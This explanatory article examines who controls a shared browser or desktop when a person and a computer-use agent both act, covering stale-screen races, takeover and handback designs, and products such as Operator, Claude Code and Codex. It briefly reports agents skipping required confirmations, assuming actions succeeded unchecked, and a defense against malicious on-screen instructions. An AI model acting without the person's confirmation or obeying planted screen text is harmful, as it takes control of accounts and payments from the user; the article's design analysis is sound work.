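# Who is in control when a person and an AI agent share a browser or computer

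## How control becomes unclear when a person and an agent share a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person would, by reading the screen or page and sending clicks and keystrokes. Some of these agents work in a browser or desktop that a person can also use. In such a shared session, the person and the agent can both act at any time, and it can be unclear which of them should.

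For example, a person might ask an agent to reserve a hotel room and watch as it fills in the form. The agent enters 14 May as the arrival date, but the person wanted the 15th, so they correct the date and wait. They cannot tell from the screen whether the agent stopped when they touched the form or is about to press "Book". The agent's last picture of the page is from before the correction, and even a new one would not show whether the person meant to fix one field or to finish the booking themselves.

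Better instructions at the start would prevent some interventions (any action by the person that changes or interrupts the agent's work), but not all. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) lists the reasons people intervened while an agent was working on the web: it chose the wrong element or acted too early, got stuck repeating itself, or ignored a requirement such as a price limit. Participants often had not stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent go against it. Intervening is therefore a normal part of using an agent.

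### The agent's loop

An agent does not watch the screen continuously. It looks, a model works out what to do, a program carries that out, and then it looks again. Developers call the program a harness, and OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, likens it to hands on the keyboard and mouse. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, gives enough detail to follow the cycle through the booking form:

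1. The harness passes the task to Claude, which asks for a screenshot and gets one.
2. Claude replies with one or more actions, for instance a click at the coordinates of the date field, then the text "14 May", then another screenshot.
3. The harness carries these out in order and stops at the first failure.
4. It reports back on each action. A screenshot comes back as an image, but for a click or a piece of typing a bare "OK" is enough.
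5. Claude reads the reports and either asks for more actions or ends with a written answer.

Typed text goes to the window or field that has the input focus. If the person clicks into the "special requests" box between the agent's click and its typing, the date ends up in that box. The agent still gets its "OK", which confirms only that the harness sent the input, and it has no sign of the mistake until the next screenshot. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests prompting it to take and assess a screenshot after each step.

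The observation-to-action gap is the time between the agent's last look at the screen and the moment its resulting input arrives. It includes the model's thinking and every earlier action in the same reply. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that windows open, close and move in the meantime, so a coordinate that was right when the agent looked may be wrong when it clicks. The paper's system, an open computer-use agent from Alibaba, lets the model decide whether to ask for a new screenshot. The model can also write short programs that carry out many operations before its next decision. Such a program can inspect the page as it runs, but it will catch a change by the person only if the model included a check for one.

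Besides taking screenshots, Anthropic's newer browser tool reads the structure of the page, as the company explains in *Build production agents with computer use*. An agent can also read a window's accessibility tree, which lists its buttons and fields with their names and current values, and operate on an element directly, without coordinates. This helps the agent act on the right element, but it doesn't show who filled in a field, because a date field that contains "15 May" looks the same whether the person or the agent entered it.

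### Why an application usually cannot tell whose click it was

The booking site usually can't tell which actions were the person's and which were the agent's. On Windows, a program can generate keystrokes and clicks through a function that inserts them into the same input stream as the person's own, according to Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)*. Raymond Chen (2025), in *You can’t simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited*, explains that the system then treats them like input from hardware. Browsers allow much the same. Playwright, one of the automation libraries that OpenAI suggests for a first prototype, sends its clicks through the browser's real input pipeline, and its developers advertise them as "indistinguishable from the real user".

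However, a Windows program can look for a flag that marks injected input, as Chen notes. Web pages have a marker too, but Deno's *Event.isTrusted* defines it as true whenever the browser dispatched the event. The marker can therefore distinguish the browser's events from those created by a script in the page, but not a person's actions from an agent's. A determined site can also try to detect an agent from its behaviour. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) draws on 1,025 recorded sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome, with a timestamp on every mouse movement, key press and scroll. An ordinary booking form makes none of these checks. Even a site that detected the agent would not know whether the agent or the person should have clicked.

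The harness is in a better position because it can keep a list of every event it sent. If its designers build it to, it can in principle exclude its own changes and attribute the rest to the person or to the page, which also changes by itself.

### What "being in control" runs together

There is no single answer to who is in control of the booking form after the correction, because "in control" can refer to whose input takes effect, who decides the next step, or who is watching. Someone working alone fills all three roles, but in a shared session they can be divided between the person and the agent.

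Logging in is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced an agent with its own remote browser, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT six months later. When Operator reached a login page, it asked the person to take over. The person typed the password, so their input took effect, but the agent had chosen when to hand over and would choose what to do with the account after the login. OpenAI promised that Operator would not collect or screenshot what the person entered, so the agent was not meant to be watching during this step.

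In watch mode, the agent may act on a sensitive site only while the person supervises. On an email or banking site, Operator chose the steps and did the typing, and the person had to watch. How much this supervision adds is debatable. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and caution that a person who is "watching" may be complacent or distracted. When people aren't required to watch, they often don't. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, logged 255 runs of a design agent used by 12 professional designers, and in 29.8% of the runs the designer did only other work.

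It is therefore better to use the word "control" more narrowly, to mean the right to act now. The party in control is the one whose input the session should follow. Because this depends on what should happen, control can be unclear even when a complete log exists. A log of the booking session would record that the person typed "15 May", but not whose turn it was afterwards.

Three more terms describe whether and how control moves between the person and the agent. In a pause, the agent stops sending input but keeps its task, and control doesn't necessarily pass to anyone. *Sidekick* (2026), a study of people who multitask while an agent works, gave participants a "PAUSE" button of this kind and a "RESET" button next to it that restarted the agent without its context. In a takeover, the person takes control from the agent, either on their own initiative or at the agent's request. Feng and colleagues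 similarly distinguish interruption, which halts the agent, from takeover, which gives the person direct control of the environment or of steps in the agent's work. In a handback, the person returns control and the agent resumes the task.

Handback can be the vaguest of these. Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* describes a service in which a script drives a browser until it needs a person, for example to log in. The person doesn't have to signal that they are done, because the script treats them as finished when the browser moves to a new page or some element appears. This works well for logins, which end with a new page, but it would work badly for the booking form, where correcting a date need not change the page or make anything new appear.

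The person intervened by correcting the form, but it is unclear whether they also took over. If the agent treats the correction as a passing fix, it carries on and may submit the booking. If it treats the correction as a takeover, it waits for the person to hand back control, which the person does not know they need to do.

### The four basic errors

Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what state an automated system is in, and so about what it will do next. The term comes from research on cockpit automation, where *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traced the problem to misidentifying the current mode and failing to understand or predict its behavior.

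A person may see a still screen and think the agent has stopped when it has not. The model may be working out its next reply, or the agent may have requested a deliberate wait, which Anthropic's tool allows for up to 300 seconds. Pressing a stop button may not settle the question, because the system could abort the action at once or finish the current step first. Feng and colleagues list both among the options. If the agent planned its actions as a batch, a click on "Book" may already be queued. Anthropic advises developers who ask people to confirm consequential actions to do so before each action, since a batch can complete several steps in one go.

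A person may also think the agent is working when it is waiting for them. In OpenAI's loop, the model stops returning actions, and the text in its last reply may be a final answer or a handoff to the person. Someone looking at the form instead of the chat sees the same motionless page in both cases. In Cloudflare's arrangement, the script could keep waiting after the person has done their part if they haven't triggered the expected page change. This error is usually less dangerous than falsely believing that the agent has stopped, though it can waste a lot of time.

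The agent can be wrong about the person too. Son and colleagues saw this in a first study, in which ten designers shared a canvas with an agent in Figma, a design program. After each cycle, the agent compared the canvas before and after but did not separate the designer's changes from its own. It sometimes reverted or misread what the designer had just done. Designers who ran into this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards. Similarly, if the person corrected "14 May" to "15 May" in the booking form, an agent could mistake the correction for its own typing error and put the wrong date back. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask that an agent account for the user's activity and not credit every change to itself.

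Finally, the person and the agent can act at the same time. A desktop ordinarily has one pointer and one input focus, and both may try to use them at once even if neither is mistaken about the situation. Microsoft warns in its documentation that even a key the person is holding down can interfere with the agent's keystrokes.

### Where the session runs

How likely these errors are depends partly on what the two parties have in common.

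On the person's own desktop, an agent may be able to see and use nearly everything. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* tells users that there is no sandbox between Claude and their applications, and that Claude's screenshots can include private documents visible on the screen. On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in the background by default, operating application windows without moving the person's pointer or taking their input focus. It also generally waits while the person is typing. But the user can switch to "Full control", which lets Claude take over the screen, so what to expect can differ greatly between settings, even with the same product on the same computer.

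When an agent works in a person's own browser, the two share mainly tabs and logged-in accounts. Claude can work in the user's own Chrome or in a separate browser built into Anthropic's app. The agent's tab may not be the one in front, which can lead to mistakes about what the agent is looking at. In one of Zhou and colleagues' test runs, the task concerned an Amazon page while a page from Taobao, another shopping site, was in the foreground. GPT-6 Astra captured the Amazon page, but Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's model, captured the Taobao page and had to switch.

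A remote browser runs on someone else's machine, and the person sees it through a live picture that they can click and type into. Operator worked this way, and so does Cloudflare's Live View. The person's own pointer and windows stay free, but both the person and the agent can still use the remote page, so everything about the corrected date still applies. A remote page is also easier to leave unwatched. Operator, for example, let people run several tasks at the same time, each in its own conversation.

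### Four answers

Designers can allow only one controller at a time. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) does this for media editing by refusing manual edits while the agent's run holds the sole right to commit changes. Designers can also let both work at once and make the agent keep track of the person's edits, as in the system Son and colleagues built after their first study went wrong. A third option is to give the agent its own window or machine. In *Sidekick*, participants did arithmetic in a browser while the agent worked in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one). Finally, the agent can learn when to yield from records of when and why people step in.

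## What happens when both act at the same moment

A person and an agent seldom press a key at the same instant. More often, the person does something during the observation-to-action gap, so the agent's input arrives on a screen that no longer matches the one it saw. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an agent on someone's own computer can't assume it has exclusive use of the pointer, keyboard or focused window. How much goes wrong depends on what the person changed.

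### Pointer, focus and clipboard

The simplest conflict is over the pointer. To click, a harness usually moves the pointer to the planned coordinates and then presses the button. If the person nudges the mouse in between, the click lands somewhere else. A harness that sends both events together leaves little time for this. Dragging is riskier because the button has to stay down while the pointer moves. If the person grabs the mouse while the agent is dragging a file to a folder, the file can end up in the wrong folder. An agent that works in background windows avoids this conflict.

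Typing can take longer than clicking, which leaves more time for the input focus to change. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of the speed of computer-use agents, timed a baseline setup at about 0.15 seconds for a click and 0.8 seconds for 100 typed characters. If the person clicks into another window during those 0.8 seconds, the start of the agent's text goes into the booking form and the rest into, say, an email. A faster setup in the benchmark typed 100 characters and returned a screenshot in a median of 0.03 seconds. Typing this fast nearly removes the risk of splitting the text, but doesn't help if the person moved the focus before the typing began.

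Even a new screenshot may not reveal that the focus has moved. *Tactile* (2026) notes that a screenshot usually doesn't show which control has the focus, and lists focus mismatch among the causes of failed steps. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), which tests whether models understand changes between screenshots, counts the focus as hidden state, along with the current selection and the clipboard. The person and the agent can also collide over the clipboard. If the agent copies a booking reference and the person then copies a phone number, the agent will paste the phone number, even though nothing on the screen looked wrong beforehand.

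Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, have reported on its forum that agents take the focus away from them. In *Cursor loses focus in chat input when in-editor browser is active*, a user of a December 2025 version kept losing focus on the chat box while typing because the agent was operating the editor's browser. Someone replied that this was a known issue caused by a conflict over focus between the browser and the chat. In *Composer hijacks focus*, a user was typing when the focus jumped to a command the agent was trying to run, and found themselves "typing in a different window/file". In *An agent finishing shouldn't silently change active window*, the editor switched to whichever agent had just finished, and the user worried about sending half a command to the wrong agent.

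These threads show that the problem exists in a real product, but not how common it is. Reports of an agent's own text ending up in the wrong place are harder to find. This may be because people notice at once when their own typing disappears, while the agent gets its usual "OK" and continues.

### When the same action hits a different target

The page can also change after the agent chooses where to click but before it clicks. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page. An agent that chose its click before the advertisement appeared can open the advertisement by mistake. In a shared session, the person can cause the same kind of mistake by scrolling, resizing the window or closing a banner.

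Security researchers call this kind of problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. It first became familiar from programs that checked a file and then opened it, when someone could swap the file in between. Jiang and colleagues define the agent's version with two conditions that must both hold:

state at check ≠ state at use, and

Bind(action, state at check) ≠ Bind(action, state at use)

"Check" is the moment when the agent captures the page, and "use" is the moment when its action reaches the page. Bind gives the element or value that the action refers to in a particular state. The two conditions are that the page has changed since the agent captured it and that the same action now refers to something else. The second condition is needed because pages constantly change in harmless ways. For example, a ticking clock doesn't alter what "click the Book button" refers to.

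The result depends heavily on how the agent specifies its clicks. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on real websites. In five of the cases the layout changed. The seven agents that clicked by screen coordinates failed all five, and the three that operated on page elements failed none. One of the seven, Midscene, read the page's structure but failed because it still clicked by coordinates. An action aimed at an element follows that element if it moves. If the element is gone, the action typically fails, which is much better than clicking whatever took its place.

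However, an agent can't always operate interface elements directly. *UI-Mate* (2026), a desktop agent, uses the macOS accessibility interface to operate buttons and fields directly, but it simulates clicks on drawing canvases and other areas that the interface doesn't expose.

Even an agent that clicks the right element can make a mistake if the person changes a value after the agent has read it. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a plane ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The agent saw a price of $500, the page raised it to $700, and the agent pressed the correct button but bought a ticket it should not have bought. All ten agents failed every case in which a value changed or a time limit expired. If the person in the hotel booking moves the arrival date from 14 to 15 May, the price could rise, and an agent that has already approved the old total might still press "Book".

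Of these cases, a Google Sheets test comes closest to involving human input. Several users edit a sheet while the agent has to enter a value in a particular cell. Here too, all ten agents made entries that conflicted with other updates. However, the test involves co-authors overwriting each other, rather than a user stepping in to correct their own agent.

### How long the agent acts on an old picture

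All of these collisions become more likely as the gap between the agent's observation and its action grows. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this gap on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

With only ten tasks and a standard deviation of 3.59 seconds, a 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about 4 to 9 seconds. The gap also varies with the task and the model. On a simple checkout page, Xu recorded a mean of 4.06 seconds with the same Claude model, while one run with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus had a gap of 35.2 seconds.

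Xu's measurements date from April 2026, and later ones on other systems are similar. *PastForward* (2026) tested an agent on a Samsung phone across 17 tasks and found that the model took an average of 8.57 seconds per step. *UI-Mate* reports a median of 2.11 seconds for the model call in a single run on a server tuned for speed. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) cites a benchmark on live devices in which agents with about eight billion parameters averaged between 2.6 and 10.6 seconds per step. These figures don't cover exactly the same interval as Xu's, since a full step includes waiting for the screen to settle and a model call excludes sending the input. Still, a gap of several seconds seems to be normal, and even a fast setup has a gap of about two seconds.

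Even when no person is using the computer, the screen changes often enough between an agent's observation and its action to cause trouble. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 100 OSWorld tasks and looked for stale actions, which fitted the screen the agent had seen but no longer fitted the screen when they arrived. With the larger of their two models, 17.4% of steps were stale. They estimated this from screen changes, so it is not a count of confirmed mistakes.

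### How likely the person is to change something in the gap

A rough calculation shows what a gap of this length means in a shared session. Assume, purely for illustration, that the person changes the input focus at random six times a minute, or 0.1 times a second. The chance of at least one change during a gap is then

1 − exp(−0.1 × gap in seconds)

For the mean gap of 6.51 seconds, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.651), or about 48%. If the gap were 0.1 seconds, it would be about 1%.

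| Gap | Source of the figure | Chance of at least one focus change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Hypothetical, with a last-moment check | 1% |
| 2.11 s | *UI-Mate*, median model call | 19% |
| 6.51 s | Xu, mean | 48% |
| 8.57 s | *PastForward*, mean model time | 58% |
| 13.23 s | Xu, longest | 73% |

The assumption that people switch windows at random and at a steady rate is crude. They may leave the computer alone for ten minutes and then click around for thirty seconds. A steady rate overstates the risk while they are away and understates it once they step in, which is when the agent is most likely to be doing something they dislike. Many focus changes are also harmless, for instance when the agent's next action is to scroll or to operate an element directly.

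A short gap makes a collision unlikely on any one action, but the risk adds up over a long task. In 20 actions with a gap of 0.1 seconds each, the agent is exposed for two seconds in total, and the chance of at least one change in that time is about 18%.

### Checking again just before acting

The obvious remedy is to check the screen again immediately before the agent acts. Xu's version compares a new screenshot with the one the agent used and aborts the action if the area around the planned click has changed noticeably, if more than 0.2% of the pixels elsewhere have changed, or if a new window's title contains a word such as "security" or "warning". The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. It aborted nothing in 30 ordinary runs and stopped every affected action in 180 trials with hostile software that visibly altered the screen.

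Checking the screen image stopped almost no attacks when the hostile change left no visible trace. Jiang and colleagues instead built a monitor that records changes to the page's elements, text and layout while the agent is planning. If it has recorded no changes when the action is ready, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system aborts the action and alerts the user. They added the monitor to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. None of the failures occurred again. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle and left about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

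These results show that the check prevents wrong actions, but not that the agent completes its task, since an agent that aborted everything would also score perfectly. Su and colleagues rebuilt Xu's check, tested it without an attacker, and let the agent choose again whenever a check failed. On OSWorld, stale actions fell only from 17.4% to 12.2% of steps. On web pages that kept changing, the larger model's success rate dropped from 39.5% to 33.3%, and the smaller model's from 34.7% to 32.0%. With 49 tasks and standard deviations of about four to six points between runs, these drops could partly be chance, but Su and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

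The paper's system, NightWatch, replaces the comparison with a small model that monitors the screen continuously. The model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target is still there, and the system can interrupt the agent's reasoning or discard a pending action. NightWatch reduced stale actions to 8.3% and raised the larger model's success on the changing pages to 44.2%, but it did not raise the smaller model's success there.

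The checks would have different weaknesses in a shared session. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels. Correcting "14 May" to "15 May" changes perhaps a couple of hundred, so Xu's check could still let a click on "Book" go ahead unless the date was within about 80 pixels of the button. Yet if the person opened a music player on the other side of the screen, the check would abort the click, even though the music is unrelated to the booking.

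Monitoring the page would avoid the second mistake, since the music player isn't part of the page, but it could still make the first. The tool that Jiang and colleagues use to detect changes reports edits to the page's text and attributes, but browsers normally store what someone types into a text box separately, as the box's current value. The tool might therefore miss the correction unless the site responded by updating something else, such as the total price. A developer could fix this by also listening for input to the form. Neither method would detect a change to the clipboard, and a change of focus may not alter the page enough to be detected.

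### Tests with a simulated person

Neither Xu nor Jiang and colleagues had the computer's owner type or click while the agent was working. They studied changing pages and hostile software. Their timing results still apply, because the agent's action takes just as long to arrive whoever changed the screen. The definition of a shifted target and the idea of checking the screen just before acting also apply. Their success rates do not carry over, because a person's changes may look quite different from those in the tests.

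*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with OSWorld-Noisy, a set of 300 desktop tasks in which a script imitates a well-meaning person using the same computer. The script might write a note in a text editor, browse folders or occasionally push the agent's window aside. In the final evaluation, it interrupted each task once. A small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 22.7% of the tasks without the interruption and 20.3% with it, a difference of about seven tasks.

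The rules of the test exclude the worst collisions. The script never types or clicks in a window that it didn't open, so it would never correct a date in a form that the agent was filling in. It also never touches the files used to judge the task, and it causes only problems that the agent can undo in a few steps. The test counted a task as solved if any one of eight attempts succeeded, which is a reasonable way to measure ability, but a person whose agent is making a booking needs the first attempt to be right. The model is also small and solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks even when left alone, so the result is weak evidence of how stronger agents would cope.

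### After an aborted action

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compared three ways to respond when a check finds that the screen has changed: keep the original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or update only the outdated detail, such as the click's coordinates. The paper tested them on small tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon, and ran each version 100 times with Qwen3.8-27B.

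When the balloon jumped once and then stayed still, running the model again let the agent hit it in 99 of 100 trials. When the balloon drifted at two pixels per second, the original click always hit, but the click always missed after the model ran again, because the balloon had moved by the time the second answer arrived. The extra model call added as much as 6.1 seconds. Updating the coordinates took about a thousandth of a second and succeeded every time in both tests.

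If a person corrects one date and then waits, a second look at the screen should be enough for the agent to get the facts right. If the person keeps editing, it may not be. With six random focus changes a minute and a gap of 6.51 seconds between the agent's look at the screen and its action, a check that caught every change would abort almost half of the agent's actions. The agent would need nearly two attempts per action on average, and it might not complete any during a burst of editing.

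Updating the action is faster, but it assumes the agent should still do what it had planned. Chen and Wang built a separate update for each kind of task, and they acknowledge these updates can't help when the right action itself changes, such as when a trading signal flips from buy to sell. In a shared session, the agent would adjust its click to the "Book" button's new position and press it, even if the person had scrolled down to read the cancellation terms before booking.

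Aborting an action doesn't settle who has control. When hostile software caused the change, this is hardly a problem, since the agent should stop and let the user decide what to do. When the user caused it, stopping could be right, or it could be an annoying interruption after a trivial fix. The check that aborts the action can't distinguish between these cases because it detects only that something changed.

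Better browser support would not change this. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept an action with a condition attached, such as the expected position of a button, and carry it out only if the condition still held. This could close the remaining 0.13-second gap, but it would only make the browser more reliable at refusing the agent's action when the condition no longer held. They also suggest letting an agent briefly freeze part of a page. If the freeze also blocked the person's input, the agent would have sole control of that part even though nobody had decided it should.

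In the hotel booking example, a good check could stop the agent from pressing "Book" just after the person corrects the date. But the agent would then take a new screenshot, find a complete form with the right date, and perhaps press "Book" a few seconds later, even if the person hadn't finished.

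## The case for one controller at a time

Designers could stop the agent from pressing "Book" too early by requiring it to wait, once the person has stepped in, until the person hands control back. More generally, they can give control to one party at a time and make every transfer explicit. The agent then doesn't have to guess from a corrected date whether the person has finished.

### Why not combine the inputs?

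A person's clicks and keystrokes can't be added to an agent's the way some other control inputs can. There is no midpoint between "Book" and "Cancel", and if the person types "15" while the agent types "14" into the same field, the form could end up with "1145". By contrast, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners have a sidestick for each pilot, and if both pilots move their sticks at once, the flight computers add the two signals, up to the most that one stick could command. The sum may be something neither pilot wanted, but it is still a meaningful command to climb, descend or roll.

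The order of actions matters too. Suppose the person is about to change the date from the 14th to the 15th just as the agent is about to press "Book". The hotel reserves a room for the 15th if the person acts first and for the 14th if the agent does. Both actions are reasonable, but the result depends on a fraction of a second. With one controller at a time, whoever acts next has at least had the chance to see what came before.

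Airbus treats simultaneous input as a mistake, even though its system can add the two pilots' sidestick signals together. Lights flash and a voice calls out "dual input", and either pilot can hold down a button that cuts out the other stick. Pilots also learn to transfer control aloud. American instructors teach a three-step exchange in which one pilot says "You have the flight controls", the other answers "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats the original words. The button can't replace this exchange, because the system's rule for whose stick counts does not ensure that both pilots know who has control. Minutes before Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, the pilot in the left seat took priority, and the pilot in the right seat took it back almost at once without announcing it.

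Software designers faced a similar problem in the early 1990s, when they built systems that let several people in different places share a program written for one user. The program was designed for a single stream of input, so the system had to choose whose input to send it. Designers called the right to provide input "the floor". In some systems the holder had to release the floor, in others anyone could seize it, and some systems gave it to another person after the holder had stopped typing for a while.

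The person should have priority over their agent, however, because they own the account and will pay for the room. They should be able to take control at any moment without the agent's agreement, while the agent should have to wait until the person returns it.

### The four states

The design can be written as a small state machine, which lists the states the session can be in and the events that move it between them.

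| State | Who has control | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acting | Agent | The agent looks and sends input | The person steps in, the agent asks for help, or a safety rule applies |
| Pausing | Agent, but only to settle the current action | The harness sends nothing new and discards queued actions | The person takes over, or tells the agent to continue |
| Person acting | Person | The agent sends nothing | The person hands control back |
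| Resuming | Agent, but only to look | The agent takes a new screenshot and makes a new plan | The agent is ready to act, or asks the person for more help |

In the hotel booking, the person clicks on the date field while the agent is acting. The session starts to pause, and the harness discards the agent's queued click on "Book". The person now has control and changes the date, reads the cancellation terms, and presses "Resume". The agent must look at the page again before it acts, and it finds the new date, the 15th, and perhaps a new price.

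This works only if touching the form counts as stepping in. If the person first had to press a "Take over" button, they might correct the date without pressing it, and the session would still be in the first state. The harness can detect the touch by checking input against the list of events it sent. A nudged mouse would also stop the agent, but a designer could prevent most of these false alarms by having the harness respond only to clicks and keys.

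Resuming needs to be a separate state because the agent's old plan may no longer make sense. If the agent went straight back to acting, it could make a click it had planned before the person changed anything. After a long absence, the hotel's page may also have expired.

### What to do with an action already under way

When the person steps in, the harness can abort the current action or let it finish first. Feng and colleagues also mention rolling back what the agent has just done. The best option depends on the action.

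A single click usually finishes before the harness can abort it, but the harness can stop a batch of clicks between any two. It can end a deliberate wait immediately, since that leaves nothing half done. How to interrupt typing is less clear. If the harness aborts halfway through an email address, it leaves a fragment that may look like a finished entry. It could instead finish the field, which takes under a second at the typing speeds in *cua-speedrun*, or delete what it had typed. Finishing is simpler, unless the person stepped in because the agent was typing into the wrong window.

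Dragging a file is the awkward case because the agent is holding the mouse button down, and the harness has to release it somewhere. Releasing it wherever the pointer is could drop the file into the wrong folder. The harness should cancel the drag if the application allows it, and otherwise drag the file back to where it started.

If the agent has already clicked "Book", pausing it may not prevent the booking, because the hotel's server may have accepted the request. The person would then have to decide whether to cancel the reservation, which might cost money. A good pause screen would therefore show the last action sent and whether its outcome is known. If the screen said only "Paused", the person might assume nothing had happened and book the room a second time.

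### From Operator to OpenAI's current products

When OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, the person could take over at any point. OpenAI trained the agent to request a takeover for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots), and to hand over when it got stuck. Before other significant actions, such as sending an email, the agent kept control but waited for the person's approval, which the table calls a pause.

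OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how many errors these rules had to prevent. On 100 typical tasks, the model without safeguards made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight could be reversed within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. On a separate set of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it, on average. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI may have assumed that people notice every mistake they are asked to confirm, which seems optimistic.

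Even on that assumption, the agent failed to ask in about one case in twelve. An agent that decides when to transfer control will sometimes be wrong, so the person needs a way to take over that doesn't depend on the agent.

On sites such as email services, watch mode paused Operator when the person became inactive or left the page, without either party having to request it. The person could resume the task on their return. A normal lock stops one party when the other wants to act, whereas watch mode let the agent act only while the person was there. Watch mode is easy to confuse with takeover, but it did not transfer control to the person. Feng and colleagues write that Operator stopped taking screenshots in watch mode, but OpenAI made that promise for takeover.

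OpenAI has since replaced these products. ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, kept takeover and watch mode but is no longer available, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* announced a browser whose agent would pause on sites such as banks to make sure the person was watching. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

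The closest current equivalent to Operator is the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, which also runs on a remote machine. The rules in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* differ from Operator's in several ways:

- For a login, ChatGPT pauses and shows a secure form. The person enters the password there, and the form sends it to the remote browser, so the person no longer has to take over the whole browser to sign in.
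- For a booking or payment, ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat. Some transactions still require the person to complete the last step.
- If ChatGPT gets stuck, it asks the person to take over. The person can also ask for a takeover and receives a link to the browser.
- The task can continue after the person has closed their computer. It pauses when ChatGPT needs information, a login or a confirmation.

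In the guide, OpenAI doesn't mention watch mode or any other requirement that the person be present on sensitive sites. Such a requirement would fit poorly with a product that people can leave running. An earlier version of the guide limited the cloud browser to public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. OpenAI seems to have moved from having the person supervise stretches of work to having them approve individual steps. This saves the person time, but a mistake in a step that doesn't trigger a confirmation can go unnoticed until the task is over.

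The takeover link also has a weakness. Someone who sees the wrong date has to write to the agent, wait for the link and open it, which is slower than clicking on the date. They also have to rely on the agent they want to interrupt to send the link. For urgent cases, OpenAI tells people to stop the task.

OpenAI's desktop app has a separate built-in browser where the person and ChatGPT can see the same page. *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains that ChatGPT can wait while the person signs in. It also describes an annotation mode, in which the person selects part of a page, leaves a comment and asks ChatGPT to address it. OpenAI presents this as a tool for reviewing pages, but it could also help avoid some takeovers. For example, the person could mark the date field with "should be the 15th" and leave the typing to the agent.

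### Locks on the person's own computer

On a personal computer, exclusive control is harder to enforce because the keyboard and mouse are in front of the person. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, handles this on a Mac. When Claude starts to use the screen, it acquires a machine-wide lock. Claude Code hides the other visible applications, except the terminal window where it runs, and a notice appears reading "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop." Pressing Esc in any application stops the current action, releases the lock, restores the hidden applications and returns control to the person. A second notice appears when Claude has finished.

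The lock prevents another Claude Code session from using the computer at the same time, but it doesn't disable the person's keyboard or mouse, so the word "lock" is a little misleading. The person can still click in the application that Claude is operating, and Anthropic does not describe such a click as a takeover. Hiding the other applications makes this less likely, since the person has less to click on, but it also keeps them from doing much else. Managing conflicts between the person and the agent therefore depends on the notice and the Esc key.

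Esc settles part of that conflict, because it stops the agent and transfers control with one keystroke. Claude Code also keeps the keystroke from reaching the application, which Anthropic intends as a defense against malicious on-screen instructions that would use Esc to dismiss a dialog. But many people press Esc to close a menu or a pop-up, and someone who does so while Claude is working will stop the agent instead, though this is the safer of the two mistakes. A more serious limit is that aborting immediately doesn't clean up a half-typed entry, so the person takes over the screen exactly as the agent left it.

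In Cowork, the version of Claude for general office work, Anthropic also makes the transfer of control from the person to Claude explicit. On recent versions of macOS, Claude normally works in background windows and asks for permission once per session, when a task first needs the full screen.

OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that can also operate desktop applications, is the strictest example of a single controller. If the person enables it, Codex can use a locked Mac. OpenAI says Codex temporarily unlocks the Mac, blocks local use and covers every display. If it detects keyboard or pointer input, it relocks the Mac and can't unlock it again until the person has unlocked it by hand. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) describes the overlay, which shows the words "Codex is Using Your Mac" and an instruction to press any key or click to unlock.

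This comes close to the state machine above. The person's first touch ends the agent's turn, that touch can't conflict with the agent's work in an application, and the agent can't take back control on its own. But it works this well because OpenAI designed it for someone away from the computer. A person sitting at the computer would have to give up the whole machine to make it equally clear who is in control.

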